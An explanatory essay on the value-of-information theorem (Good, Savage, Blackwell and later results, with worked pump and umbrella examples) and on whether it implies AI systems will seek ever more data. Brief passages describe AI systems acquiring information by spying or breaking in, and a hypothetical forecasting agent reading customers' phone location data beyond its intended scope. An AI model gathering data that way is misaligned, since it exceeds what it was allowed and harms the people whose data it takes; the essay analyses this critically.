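# The value of information and the incentive of goal-directed learners to gather more data

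## The argument and the terms it needs

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by making an observation before it acts than by acting straight away. The concept comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. For example, a doctor may order a blood test before prescribing a drug, and an oil company may survey a field before drilling. The central theorem, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms states it in *The Value of Knowledge*, is that an informed decision always has at least as high an expected utility as an uninformed one, and a strictly higher one if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Skyrms credits the proof to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, and finds earlier versions in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s.

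This theorem is relevant to the risks of advanced AI. If looking before acting never hurts, a capable system would seem to have a reason to gather more information, whatever its goal. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued more broadly that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one. The resources were at first physical. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed space, time, free energy and matter. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explicitly includes information, which he expects systems to acquire "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". Even a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would seek money for chess books and tutors.

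The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name in 2012. A convergent instrumental goal is useful as a means to a wide range of final goals, so one can predict that an agent will pursue it without knowing the agent's final goals. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates and includes information among the goals that they and others have proposed. It also gives a formal version of the claim that connects it to Good's theorem.

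Set out in steps, the argument from the theorem to a forecast about data runs like this:

1. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility.
2. Capable learners approximately maximise expected utility.
3. Data supplies information.
4. So capable learners will seek more data.
5. So the data they collect will grow, and in time will outgrow what their designers intended.

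The opening premise is mathematical, and the rest are claims about machines and the people who run them. Those claims use several words whose everyday meanings are too loose for the argument.

### States, options and signals

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates most of the terms the argument needs. Someone about to go for a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The options are taking it and leaving it. The state is whether it rains, a fact outside the walker's control that affects how things turn out. Each combination of an option and a state leads to an outcome, and the walker's utility for that outcome is a number for how good the walker considers it.

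| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 |

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. This walker's credence in rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities across the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker ends up dry and encumbered either way. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

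The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet a little less, so that the utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes are still ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. "Utility" does not imply pleasure or selfishness. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, and a chess robot whose choices consistently favour winning has a utility function in that sense whether or not it feels anything.

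We can add to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example a forecaster who predicts rain on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. The forecast is a signal, meaning an observation whose result depends, perhaps imperfectly, on the state of the world. The standard rule for learning from a signal is conditionalisation, in which the agent replaces its credences with those conditional on what it has learned. Out of 100 days like this one, the walker expects 60 wet days, 48 of them with a forecast of rain, and 40 dry days, 8 of them with a forecast of rain. The walker's credence in rain should therefore rise to 48/56 (about 0.86) after a forecast of rain and fall to 12/44 (about 0.27) after a forecast of dry weather.

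Free information is a signal that costs nothing and changes neither the available options nor the state they act on. Skyrms illustrates the second condition, which is easy to overlook, with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Costello is sure the match is dry because he lit it a little earlier to check. The test was easy and highly informative, but it used up the match. Skyrms also points out that the theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise on what it sees and then pick the option that looks best.

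If "data" in the third premise means recorded signals, the premise is nearly true by definition but establishes little. A second copy of a file is data, but it adds no information to the first. A table of strangers' shoe sizes does provide plenty of information, though none that helps the walker.

### Three claims about what information is worth

"Information is valuable" can express at least three different claims, and much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing them. All three concern the value of information. This is the expected utility of acting after seeing a signal minus the expected utility of acting without seeing it, before subtracting any utility lost in obtaining the signal.

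The weakest claim is that this value is never negative. The theorem establishes this for free information, roughly because an agent can always ignore what it has seen and act as it would have anyway.

For the value to be strictly positive, some possible result of the signal has to change what the agent does. With the utilities in the table, the walker will leave the umbrella at home only if the credence in rain drops below 0.5. Suppose a neighbour guesses the weather correctly 55% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. If the neighbour guesses "dry", the walker's credence in rain falls only from 0.6 to about 0.55. The walker takes the umbrella whatever the neighbour guesses, so the guess has zero value to the walker even though it carries information about the weather. The theorem doesn't rule out that most of the world's data is like this for most agents, and an agent has no incentive to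 gather data that has no value to it.

An even stronger claim is that a signal's value exceeds the utility lost in getting it. The professional forecast changes the walker's decision when it predicts dry weather, because leaving the umbrella is then better. Averaged over both possible forecasts, waiting for the forecast and then choosing has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for choosing now, so the forecast is worth 1. If waiting would reduce the walker's utility by 1.5, a walker who maximises expected utility sets off without the forecast.

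The theorem proves only the weakest of these claims. Getting from "free information never hurts" to "capable learners will seek more data" requires the strongest, and requires it to hold for each further observation. Gathering data also takes sensors, storage and time that could be used for other things. Tarsney, who still thinks the theorem is informative, concedes that information is "never or almost never literally free".

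Omohundro's theory predicts that a rational system will want to gather data, but also that this incentive has a limit. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a rational system divides its resources, including the hardware for sense organs, so that a little more would add the same expected utility in every part of the system. Such a system would stop adding sensors once the next piece of hardware could do more good elsewhere. That point might come late if sensors need few resources and the goal is demanding.

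### What counts as a learner

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro gave a well-known defence of the premise that capable learners approximately maximise expected utility. An agent that prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Other agents can also take its money by offering it bets that it will accept and is sure to lose. According to the expected utility theorem of economics, as Omohundro presents it, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it maximised expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (here equivalent to conditionalisation). Competition gradually removes the irrationalities that rivals are currently exploiting, and a system able to redesign itself would also remove those that nobody has exploited yet.

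If this is right, the agent meets both of the theorem's conditions, since it chooses well and learns by the rule. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this type, and adopts expected utility maximisation as the field's standard assumption while calling it a substantive one. The scepticism seems reasonable. The circular traveller shows that inconsistency can waste resources, but not that training or competition will find every inconsistency, and nobody has a reason to remove a weakness that does no harm in practice. Omohundro allows for some of this, since the self-improving system removes its irrationalities only where doing so doesn't take too many resources. The word "approximately" therefore matters a good deal, and the premise doesn't specify how close the approximation has to be for the prediction about data to follow.

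There is also the question of what sort of thing the premise is about. People apply the word "learner" to at least three.

One term the argument needs is "agent", meaning something that chooses actions, some of which are ways of finding things out. A robot that can open a door and look before it plans a route is an agent. So are many systems built around language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that underlie chatbots. Tarsney observes that a language model isn't particularly agentic on its own, but becomes part of an agent when a user supplies an objective, the model produces a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds back the results. The theorem is about agents because only an agent can choose whether to look.

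A model fitted to a fixed dataset has no such choice. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the data, and no step lets the model choose between making another observation and stopping. More data might well make the model more accurate, but that alone does not give it an incentive to gather more.

The pipeline is the whole arrangement of people, software and models that selects data, trains on it and evaluates the result. When a pipeline takes in more data every year, it is usually because somebody decided that it should. A research team may have found that its last model improved with a larger dataset, or a manager may have a budget to spend. The theorem might describe some of these people individually, but it describes the pipeline only if the pipeline as a whole acts on something like a single set of credences and utilities, and most organisations do not.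 Growth in a pipeline's data is therefore poor evidence that the model inside it has any incentive to gather more.

The same system can fit all of these descriptions at different times. For example, engineers train a language model on a fixed body of text, a company uses the model in an agent that searches the web, and the company then decides to train the next model on the records of those searches. The statement "the system seeks more data" may be true of the agent during a search and of the company throughout, but false of the model during training.

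### Collection creep

The argument ends with a forecast that a system's data collection will grow beyond the scope its designers intended. This growth is called collection creep. A scope can specify the kinds of data, their sources, the people they describe and the purpose they serve.

Whether gathering data counts as creep depends on what the system was meant to do, not on how much data it gathers. If a weather service is meant to read ten thousand stations every minute under agreements with their owners, doing so is not creep, even if the number of stations doubles on schedule every year. If the service's forecasting agent starts reading the location histories on customers' phones because people's movements turn out to predict showers, that is creep, however little data it reads. The routes to information that Omohundro lists differ in the same way. A system can trade for data or acquire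 better sensors while doing what its designers intended, but spying and breaking in will fall outside almost any scope that a designer would write down.

An agent can thus have an incentive to gather data without having an incentive to exceed its scope. The forecasting agent, for example, might satisfy its incentive entirely by reading the permitted stations more often. Creep can follow only if an observation outside the scope would bring the agent a net benefit, the agent is able to make that observation, and nothing in its utilities or surroundings outweighs the benefit. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this last exception with the word "unless".

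The definition needs care when applied to a pipeline, because the people who set the scope are part of the system that collects the data. If the weather company changes its rules to allow the collection of phone data and then collects it, the designers intend the new collection, so it isn't creep in the sense used here. Customers who agreed to the old rules may still have good reason to object. Creep in a pipeline tends to happen through oversight. For example, one team turns on an extra data source to trace a fault, nobody turns it off, and a year later the company holds records that no one decided it should have.

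## Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The theorem holds because an agent can always ignore a signal.

An operator has a credence of 0.3 that a pump is faulty. Replacing the pump costs 40 whatever its condition. Leaving a faulty pump in place costs 100, and leaving a sound one costs nothing. If utility is the negative of cost, maximising expected utility means minimising expected cost. Leaving the pump has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so an operator who must act now leaves it. Replacing it is better only if the credence in a fault exceeds 0.4.

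The operator now gets a free sensor whose lamp shows red on 80% of faulty pumps and green on 80% of sound ones. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) treats this kind of problem as a choice between plans. A plan fixes in advance which option to take after each possible result. With two options and two readings, the operator has four plans.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
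| Leave the pump whatever the lamp shows | 30 |
| Replace the pump whatever the lamp shows | 40 |
| Replace on red, leave on green | 21.2 |
| Leave on red, replace on green | 48.8 |

The best plan is to follow the lamp. It costs 21.2, compared with 30 for acting now, so the reading is worth 8.8. Two of the plans ignore the lamp, and these are the same two options the operator had without it. As Savage puts it, the person is "free to ignore the observation". The lamp therefore only adds plans, and adding plans can't make the best available plan worse.

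Savage's example is a shopper who is unsure how good some grapes are and can buy zero, one, two or three pounds. Buying one pound is best on the shopper's initial credences, with an expected utility of 1. If the shopper can first taste a few grapes, with five possible results, there are 1,024 plans for how much to buy after each result. The best plan has an expected utility of about 1.26, so the tasting is worth 0.26. A shopper who knew the quality for certain would have an expected utility of 2 and would never buy two pounds. The taster sometimes buys two pounds as a compromise, because tasting leaves some uncertainty.

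### The proof

Good's proof compares two orders of the same two operations, averaging over signals and picking the best option, so it doesn't need to list the plans. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the full proof.

Write P(s) for the agent's credence in state s, P(k | s) for the probability of signal k in that state, and U(a, s) for the utility of option a in that state. Then define

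g(a, k) = Σₛ P(s) × P(k | s) × U(a, s).

This is the part of option a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the signal is k. For the pump and the 80% lamp, the values are:

| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | −24 | −6 | −30 |
| Replace | −15.2 | −24.8 | −40 |
| Larger entry in the column | −15.2 | −6 | −21.2 |

The proof has four steps.

1. An agent that acts now gets one option for all signals. Adding up g(a, k) over the signals gives the option's ordinary expected utility, because in any state the probabilities of the signals add up to 1. The agent picks the option with the largest total, so acting now is worth maxₐ Σₖ g(a, k). For the pump this is −30.
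2. An agent that waits sees some signal k and conditionalises on it. Its expected utility for option a is then g(a, k) / P(k), where P(k) is the overall probability of that signal. It picks the option for which this is largest.
3. Before looking, the agent doesn't know which signal it will see, so it averages these best values, weighting each by P(k). The weights cancel the divisions by P(k), and acting later is worth Σₖ maxₐ g(a, k). For the pump this is −15.2 − 6 = −21.2.
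4. Let b be an option that is best now. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as b's entry. So the sum of the largest entries is at least as large as b's total, which is the value of acting now.

Since step 4 holds for any table of numbers, the result doesn't depend on what the agent wants, how many options it has or how reliable the signal is.

However, this result is about expectations, and looking at the lamp can still turn out badly. There is a 14% chance that the pump is sound but the lamp shows red, in which case the operator spends 40 unnecessarily. There is a 24% chance that the pump is faulty and the lamp shows red, which saves 60. The value of the reading is the expected saving minus the expected waste, 0.24 × 60 − 0.14 × 40 = 8.8.

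### When the value is more than zero

The two sides of the inequality are equal if b has the largest entry, or ties for it, in every column. A free signal therefore has strictly positive value exactly when no single option is among the best after every signal that has positive probability.

Torsell describes the inequality as strict unless the set of best options is the same for every result, which slightly overstates when information has value because options can tie. If the operator were indifferent between leaving and replacing the pump when the lamp was red, but preferred leaving it when the lamp was green, the sets would differ. But the operator would lose nothing by always leaving the pump, so the lamp would be worth zero.

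A sensor that is right 60% of the time in either state is informative but worth nothing, like the neighbour's guess about the weather. The entries for leaving the pump are now −18 under red and −12 under green, and those for replacing it are −18.4 and −21.6, so leaving it is better in both columns. A red lamp raises the operator's credence in a fault from 0.3 to about 0.39, but replacing the pump is better only if that credence is above 0.4.

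As the sensor improves, its value stays at zero until it is right about 60.9% of the time. Each further percentage point of accuracy adds 0.46. A sensor that is never wrong is worth 18, the value of perfect information, because an operator who always knows the pump's condition pays 40 in the 30% of cases with a fault and nothing otherwise, which lowers the expected cost from 30 to 12.

### The best achievable utility as a curve

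The theorem also has a geometric version, which explains these numbers. On a graph of expected utility against the credence in a fault, leaving the pump is a straight line that falls from 0 at credence 0 to −100 at credence 1, and replacing it is a flat line at −40. At each credence the agent chooses whichever option has the higher line, so the best achievable expected utility falls until the credence reaches 0.4 and is flat from there on.

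This curve is convex, which means a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, however many options there are.

A signal moves the agent along the horizontal axis. With the 80% sensor, a red reading raises the operator's credence in a fault to about 0.63, and a green reading lowers it to about 0.10. Red has a probability of 0.38 and green 0.62, so the average of the two new credences, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.3, where the operator started. An agent that updates by conditionalisation can expect its credence to move, but the average of its possible new credences always equals its current one.

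The value of the signal is the gap, at a credence of 0.3, between the curve and the straight line joining the points on the curve above 0.10 and 0.63. The line is at −21.2 and the curve is at −30, so the signal is worth 8.8. The gap can't be negative because the curve is convex, a result called Jensen's inequality.

The 60% sensor moves the credence only to 0.39 or 0.22. Both points are on the sloping part of the curve, so the line joining them runs along the curve and leaves no gap. Savage proves that, in problems with two states, a signal has zero value exactly when it is certain to leave the credence within a single straight stretch of the curve. Savage calls such a signal, like the 60% sensor here, irrelevant to the decision, and reserves "utterly irrelevant" for one that has the same probabilities in every state and so never moves the credence.

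Savage also uses the curve to find an upper limit on the value of information. The line joining the curve's two ends represents perfect information, and no signal about the pump can be worth more than the gap between that line and the curve. The gap is 18 at a credence of 0.3, peaks at 24 at 0.4, and falls to 20 at 0.5. The operator is most uncertain about the pump at 0.5 but would gain most from perfect information at 0.4, where the two options are equally good, so an agent's uncertainty does not measure how much it would gain from learning more.

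The straight stretches exist because the operator has only two options. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, considered an agent that can adjust its actions continuously. Under his assumptions, the curve bends everywhere, and the gain from learning a new fact is positive unless that fact is irrelevant to the uncertain proposition. Suppose, for example, that the operator can turn the pump down by any fraction x, at a cost of 100(1 − x)² if it is faulty and 100x² if it is sound. The best x equals the credence in a fault, so at a credence of 0.3 the expected cost is 21. Reading the 60% sensor first lowers this to about 20.3, so the sensor is worth about 0.7, whereas it was worth nothing when the operator had only two options.

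An agent that can finely adjust its behaviour can gain at least a little from almost any relevant information, while an agent with only a few coarse options can ignore most of what it might learn. The gain may be tiny, though, and the time or resources needed to gather the information could easily outweigh it.

### Blackwell's ordering of signals

The value of a signal also depends on the stakes. If replacing the pump cost 35 instead of 40, the 60% sensor would be worth 1.9. This raises the question of whether one signal can be better than another for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell addressed it in *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), a paper given at a 1950 symposium. It defines one experiment as more informative than a second if any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. Blackwell credits this comparison to H.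 F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman.

Blackwell's theorem connects this with a purely statistical relation between signals. One signal is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if the other is a degraded copy of it. To degrade a signal is to scramble its results with a random device that has no access to the true state. For example, somebody who flips one in three of the 80% sensor's readings at random gets a signal that is right 60% of the time:

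0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

So nobody should ever prefer the 60% sensor to the 80% one, if both are free.

In one direction, the theorem follows because the owner of the 80% sensor could scramble its readings to match the 60% sensor's and then follow any plan designed for the 60% sensor, with the same expected results. Having the better sensor therefore can't be a disadvantage. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no amount of scrambling turns one signal into another, the second signal is better for some decision.

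Two further sensors illustrate this. An alarm-prone sensor shows red on every faulty pump but also on half of the sound ones. A reticent sensor never shows red on a sound pump but shows red on only half of the faulty ones. Scrambling can't turn either into the other. At the original costs, the alarm-prone sensor is worth 4 and the reticent one 9. If replacement costs only 10, the operator replaces the pump by default, so a sensor helps only if it can assure the operator that the pump is sound. The alarm-prone sensor does this whenever it shows green and is worth 3.5, while the reticent sensor is worth nothing.

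Blackwell's 1951 paper proves the easy direction in general but the hard direction only for problems with two states, and leaves open whether the hard direction holds for more. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Charles Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and extends the result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

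QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative signal spreads the agent's later credences more widely around the same average. Because the agent's maximum expected utility is a convex function of its credences, a wider spread cannot lower the average utility it expects.

Blackwell's theorem implies that a whole dataset is at least as good as any part of it for every decision, set of utilities and initial credence, because throwing away data is one way of degrading the dataset. This is a good reason to count information among the convergent instrumental goals, but the extra data may still be worth nothing to a particular agent.

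Extra data is sometimes worth nothing to anyone. Savage devotes several pages to sufficient statistics, which are summaries as useful as the full data for every decision about the states in question. Suppose that each pump of a certain make has the same unknown chance of failing, independently of the others. To learn about that chance, an agent that has tested 1,000 pumps needs to keep only the number that failed, because knowing which tests failed adds nothing. Savage points out that summaries like this can save a lot of work in storing data. An agent that wanted information only for decisions about the states in question would have no reason to hoard the raw records.

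### Who found the theorem

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about probability. A horse might have one probability of winning given what a gambler knows about its jockey, and another given everything the gambler knows. If both calculations are correct, why should the gambler bet using the one based on more evidence? Torsell traces versions of the puzzle to C. D. Broad in 1914 and to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called a closely related question "highly perplexing".

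Ramsey answered it in his two manuscript pages, which contain the curve, a proof that it is convex, and a drawing in which a vertical segment marks the gain from learning. He died in January 1930 without publishing them. Skyrms came across them in an archive in 1986, and they appeared in print in 1990.

The first published version is by Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge. While she was there, or soon after, she read another of Ramsey's unpublished papers, "Truth and Probability", and she acknowledges its influence. Her paper of January 1931 compares two people who make the same series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates the comparison with a bag of coins. Suppose 40% of the coins are red and land heads 80% of the time, and the rest are blue and land heads 30% of the time. A coin drawn at random then lands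 heads half the time, so a gambler who can't see the colours has no edge in an even-money bet. A gambler who can see them bets on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and wins an average of 0.48 units per one-unit bet.

Hosiasson gives two arguments. In one, she assumes that the gambler's probabilities match the actual frequencies and concludes that the better-informed gambler will in fact end up with at least as much. In the other, she considers expected gains and drops most of that assumption. This argument is much closer to Good's proof. Torsell notes that Hosiasson's result covers only a special sequence of bets, whereas Good's covers decisions in general. The Gestapo murdered Hosiasson in Vilnius in 1942, and later writers on the theorem largely overlooked her paper.

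Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954, as part of a general theory of rational choice that later proofs used as their framework. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard calculated, as an example, how much a construction company should be willing to pay for information before it bids for a contract.

Good's 1967 note responded to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had revived the old puzzle ten years earlier with the example of the horse. Ayer had asked about evidence that the gambler already has, while Good's proof concerns new observations. Good replied that looking something up in one's own records is also an observation, so by the theorem, one should do it as long as the cost is negligible. However, Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, observes that one can safely leave out irrelevant evidence because it doesn't change the probability.

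According to Richard Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, the main contribution was not the inequality itself but the definition of what gathering evidence is worth in practice, which Hosiasson, Ramsey, Blackwell and Good all give. On this definition, a set of credences is worth the utility of the option it would lead the agent to choose. Pettigrew's view seems right, since the inequality takes only a line or two to prove once the definition is in place. The definition also explains why so much information has no value, because credences that lead to the same choice have the same worth.

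### Evidence that falls short of certainty

In Good's proof, the agent becomes certain of the signal. Real observations are often murkier. The operator might glimpse the sensor's lamp through steam and come away 70% confident that it was red. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The agent keeps its credences conditional on red and conditional on green, and averages them using its new confidence in each colour. With the 80% sensor, the operator's credence in a fault would be

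0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.47.

That is still enough to justify replacing the pump.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to agents that learn in this way and includes Savage's and Good's result as a special case. The operator may be unable to describe exactly what a glimpse through steam looks like, but can list in advance the credences it might produce. As Skyrms explains, the proof treats each possible set of final credences as if it were the result of an experiment.

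This argument requires that the agent trust the process that will change its mind. On the supposition that it will end up with certain final credences, its present credence in any proposition must equal the credence those final credences give it. For example, on the supposition that the glimpse will leave it 47% confident of a fault, the operator should now be 47% confident of a fault. The agent's expected future credence then equals its present one. Because the curve is convex, its average height across the possible future credences is at least its height at the present credence, so the agent expects to do at least as well by getting the free information before it chooses.

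Skyrms points out that this argument no longer depends on where the change in credence comes from. An agent might think about a problem for longer, and if it regards the thinking as a trustworthy way to improve its credences, free thinking can't lower its expected utility either. The theorem therefore supports reflection and calculation as much as it supports collecting data. An operator who already has a year of maintenance logs might learn more from analysing them than from installing another sensor.

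### The assumptions

Skyrms accepts the assumptions behind Good's proof for the moment, but takes care to state them. Besides the requirement that the observation costs nothing, they are:

1. **The choice of option is not evidence about the state.** The agent ranks its options by averaging their utilities with the same credences in the states for every option. In the pump example, the operator uses a credence of 0.3 in a fault when evaluating both leaving and replacing. Some versions of decision theory use credences conditional on the option instead.
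2. **Looking leaves the problem as it was.** Costello's test of the match broke this condition.
3. **The agent is certain that it will conditionalise.** Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that a captor is about to put a worm in his brain. The worm will make him conditionalise on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Graves's extension replaces this assumption with trust in the agent's own future credences.
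4. **The agent is certain that it will then choose the best option.** A compulsive loser who learns correctly from the experiment but then picks the option with the lowest expected utility has no reason to want the result.

The last two assumptions concern the agent's beliefs about itself, so behaving well is not enough to satisfy them. An operator who would read the lamp correctly and act on it sensibly, but who seriously doubts this beforehand, might expect to do worse by looking. The proof doesn't cover that operator, because step 3 calculates the value of waiting from what the agent expects to do.

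## What one more observation is worth, and when to stop

Good's theorem establishes that the expected value of free information is never negative, but it doesn't determine how large that value is. A reading of the pump's lamp could be worth anything from nothing to as much as certainty would be, and an operator who has to pay for readings needs to know how much the next one is worth.

Decision analysts call the value of a planned sample of observations its expected value of sample information, a term that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised in the 1960s. The calculation is the same as for a single reading, with each possible sample in place of each possible result. The ceiling, as on Savage's curve, is the value of perfect information:

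Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s).

For the pump this is 18, so the operator can turn down any inspection priced above that without asking what it involves.

### Reading the lamp again

Suppose the operator can read the lamp repeatedly. Each reading is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent given the pump's condition. If a stuck relay caused the errors, a second reading would repeat the first and be worth nothing. Each red reading multiplies the odds of a fault by four, and each green one divides them by four. With an initial credence of 0.3 in a fault, the operator does best to replace the pump if reds outnumber greens and to leave it otherwise.

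| Number of readings | Total value | Added by the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 15.7 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 16.5 | 0.7 |

The third reading adds more than the second because it can break a tie. A second reading changes the decision only if the first was red and the second is green, which returns the operator's credence to 0.3 and makes leaving the pump the better option. This happens with probability 0.16 and saves 10, so the second reading adds 1.6. The third reading matters when the first two disagree, which happens with probability 0.32. The operator is then back at the initial credence, where one reading is worth 8.8, so the third reading adds 0.32 × 8.8, or about 2.8.

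Now suppose each reading costs 2 and the operator must decide how many to buy before seeing any of them. An operator who considers one extra reading at a time stops after the first, because the second adds only 1.6. But the second and third together cost 4 and add 4.4, so the best number to buy is three, for a net gain of 7.2 compared with 6.8 for one.

This unevenness is common. According to *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*, the value of processing evidence can have repeated regions of increasing returns, with kinks where the evidence starts to change the action. Frazier and Powell find a related effect in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*. When an agent has a limited number of measurements to find the best of many alternatives that look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all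 equally. An agent that reasons well about information may therefore collect a lot of data about a few things and none about the rest.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. The pump that the operator can turn down by any fraction is a good example, because even a weak sensor has some value there. Improving the sensor from 50% accuracy, which is pure noise, to 51% is worth about 0.007, while improving it from 99% to 100% is worth nearly 1.

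A slightly informative signal is worth very little because the gain is the product of two small changes. The signal makes some results slightly more likely in some states, and the agent adjusts its option slightly to the result. The first change gains nothing if the agent takes the same option after every result, as it would without information. The second makes almost no difference by itself when the agent is near the best option. If accuracy rises by a small amount θ above 50%, the gain is roughly proportional to θ².

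Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the conditions for the result and extend it. The original theorem assumes finitely many states and signals, with signal probabilities that change smoothly as information increases from zero. It also requires an optimal plan that picks the same option for every signal at zero information and changes continuously from there. If the theorem holds and information has any value, its returns must increase over some range. An agent's demand for information then jumps from nothing to a substantial amount as its price falls.

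These conditions can fail in several ways, one of which is that the agent starts out exactly indifferent. For example, an operator with a credence of 0.4 and only the two original options gains 0.48 from every percentage point of accuracy above 50%, including the first. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) notes that exact indifference should not be expected often in real life, but *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) models a setting that tends to produce it. Agents decide one after another and earn a premium for choosing the less popular option, so later agents can move towards indifference as one option becomes popular. At indifference, the value of a weak signal with normally distributed noise grows with the square root of its precision (one divided by the variance of the noise). If the price is proportional to precision, some small purchase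 is therefore always worthwhile.

Information can also come as a small chance of learning a lot. Suppose a sensor usually stays blank but shows the pump's true condition with probability θ. It is worth 18θ, so its value rises in proportion to θ, starting from θ = 0. Chade and Schlee give similar examples, in which a rare result resolves the uncertainty.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the result depends on how information is measured. Chade and Schlee show that stretching the scale doesn't remove the difficulty, because it stretches the cost curve too. But Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, while another, adversarial one almost never does. The safer conclusion is that nobody can assume the first observation is the most valuable, or that an agent that declines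 one observation would also decline ten. This doesn't mean that information always has increasing returns at first.

### How fast the value falls in large samples

For large samples the picture is simpler. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, consider an agent with finitely many options and states that decides in advance how many independent observations to buy. The gap between the value of n observations and the value of perfect information is approximately

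c × ρⁿ / √n.

Here c depends on the agent's utilities, the agent's credences and the signal. The number ρ depends only on the signal. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more informative signals. With more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines ρ.

The gap shrinks exponentially, and so does the value of each further observation. Demand therefore grows very slowly as the price falls. When the price p is low, the best number of observations is roughly log p / log ρ. If ρ is 0.8, cutting the price by 90% adds about ten observations, however many the agent was already buying.

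The formula for ρ gives 0.8 for the pump's lamp, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover the lamp. Moscarini and Smith exclude signals whose evidence accumulates in equal steps, as it does with the red and green readings. These equal steps keep the added values in the table alternating, but the gap still shrinks at close to the same exponential rate.

Once the price is low enough, a better signal also reduces the number of observations the agent buys. For a 99% sensor, ρ is about 0.2, so a tenfold cut in price adds only one or two readings. Because cheaper sensors increase the number of readings and more accurate ones reduce it, progress in sensing will make agents take more readings only if the effect of price is larger.

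These conclusions depend on having finitely many states and options. Suppose instead the operator wants to estimate a continuous quantity, such as the pump's rate of wear, and loses utility in proportion to the squared error. If the readings are independent and equally precise, and the operator has little prior knowledge, the expected loss after n readings is proportional to 1/n. The best number of readings is then proportional to 1/√p, so cutting the price p to a hundredth multiplies that number by ten. The prediction loss of trained models also tends to fall slowly as data grows, so this second pattern is probably the better guide for them.

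### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An agent that sees each result before deciding whether to continue can do better than one that fixes the number of observations in advance. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how this idea entered statistics. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs using a fixed number of test firings, say 1,000. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer long before the end. The statisticians Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman couldn't fully work out when to stop, so they took the problem to Abraham Wald, who developed sequential analysis in response.

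Wald's test uses the likelihood ratio, which for the pump is the probability of the readings so far if it is faulty, divided by their probability if it is sound. The operator picks two error rates, α for calling a sound pump faulty and β for calling a faulty pump sound. Wald's recommended stopping rule is:

- conclude that the pump is faulty once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α;
- conclude that it is sound once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α);
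- otherwise take another reading.

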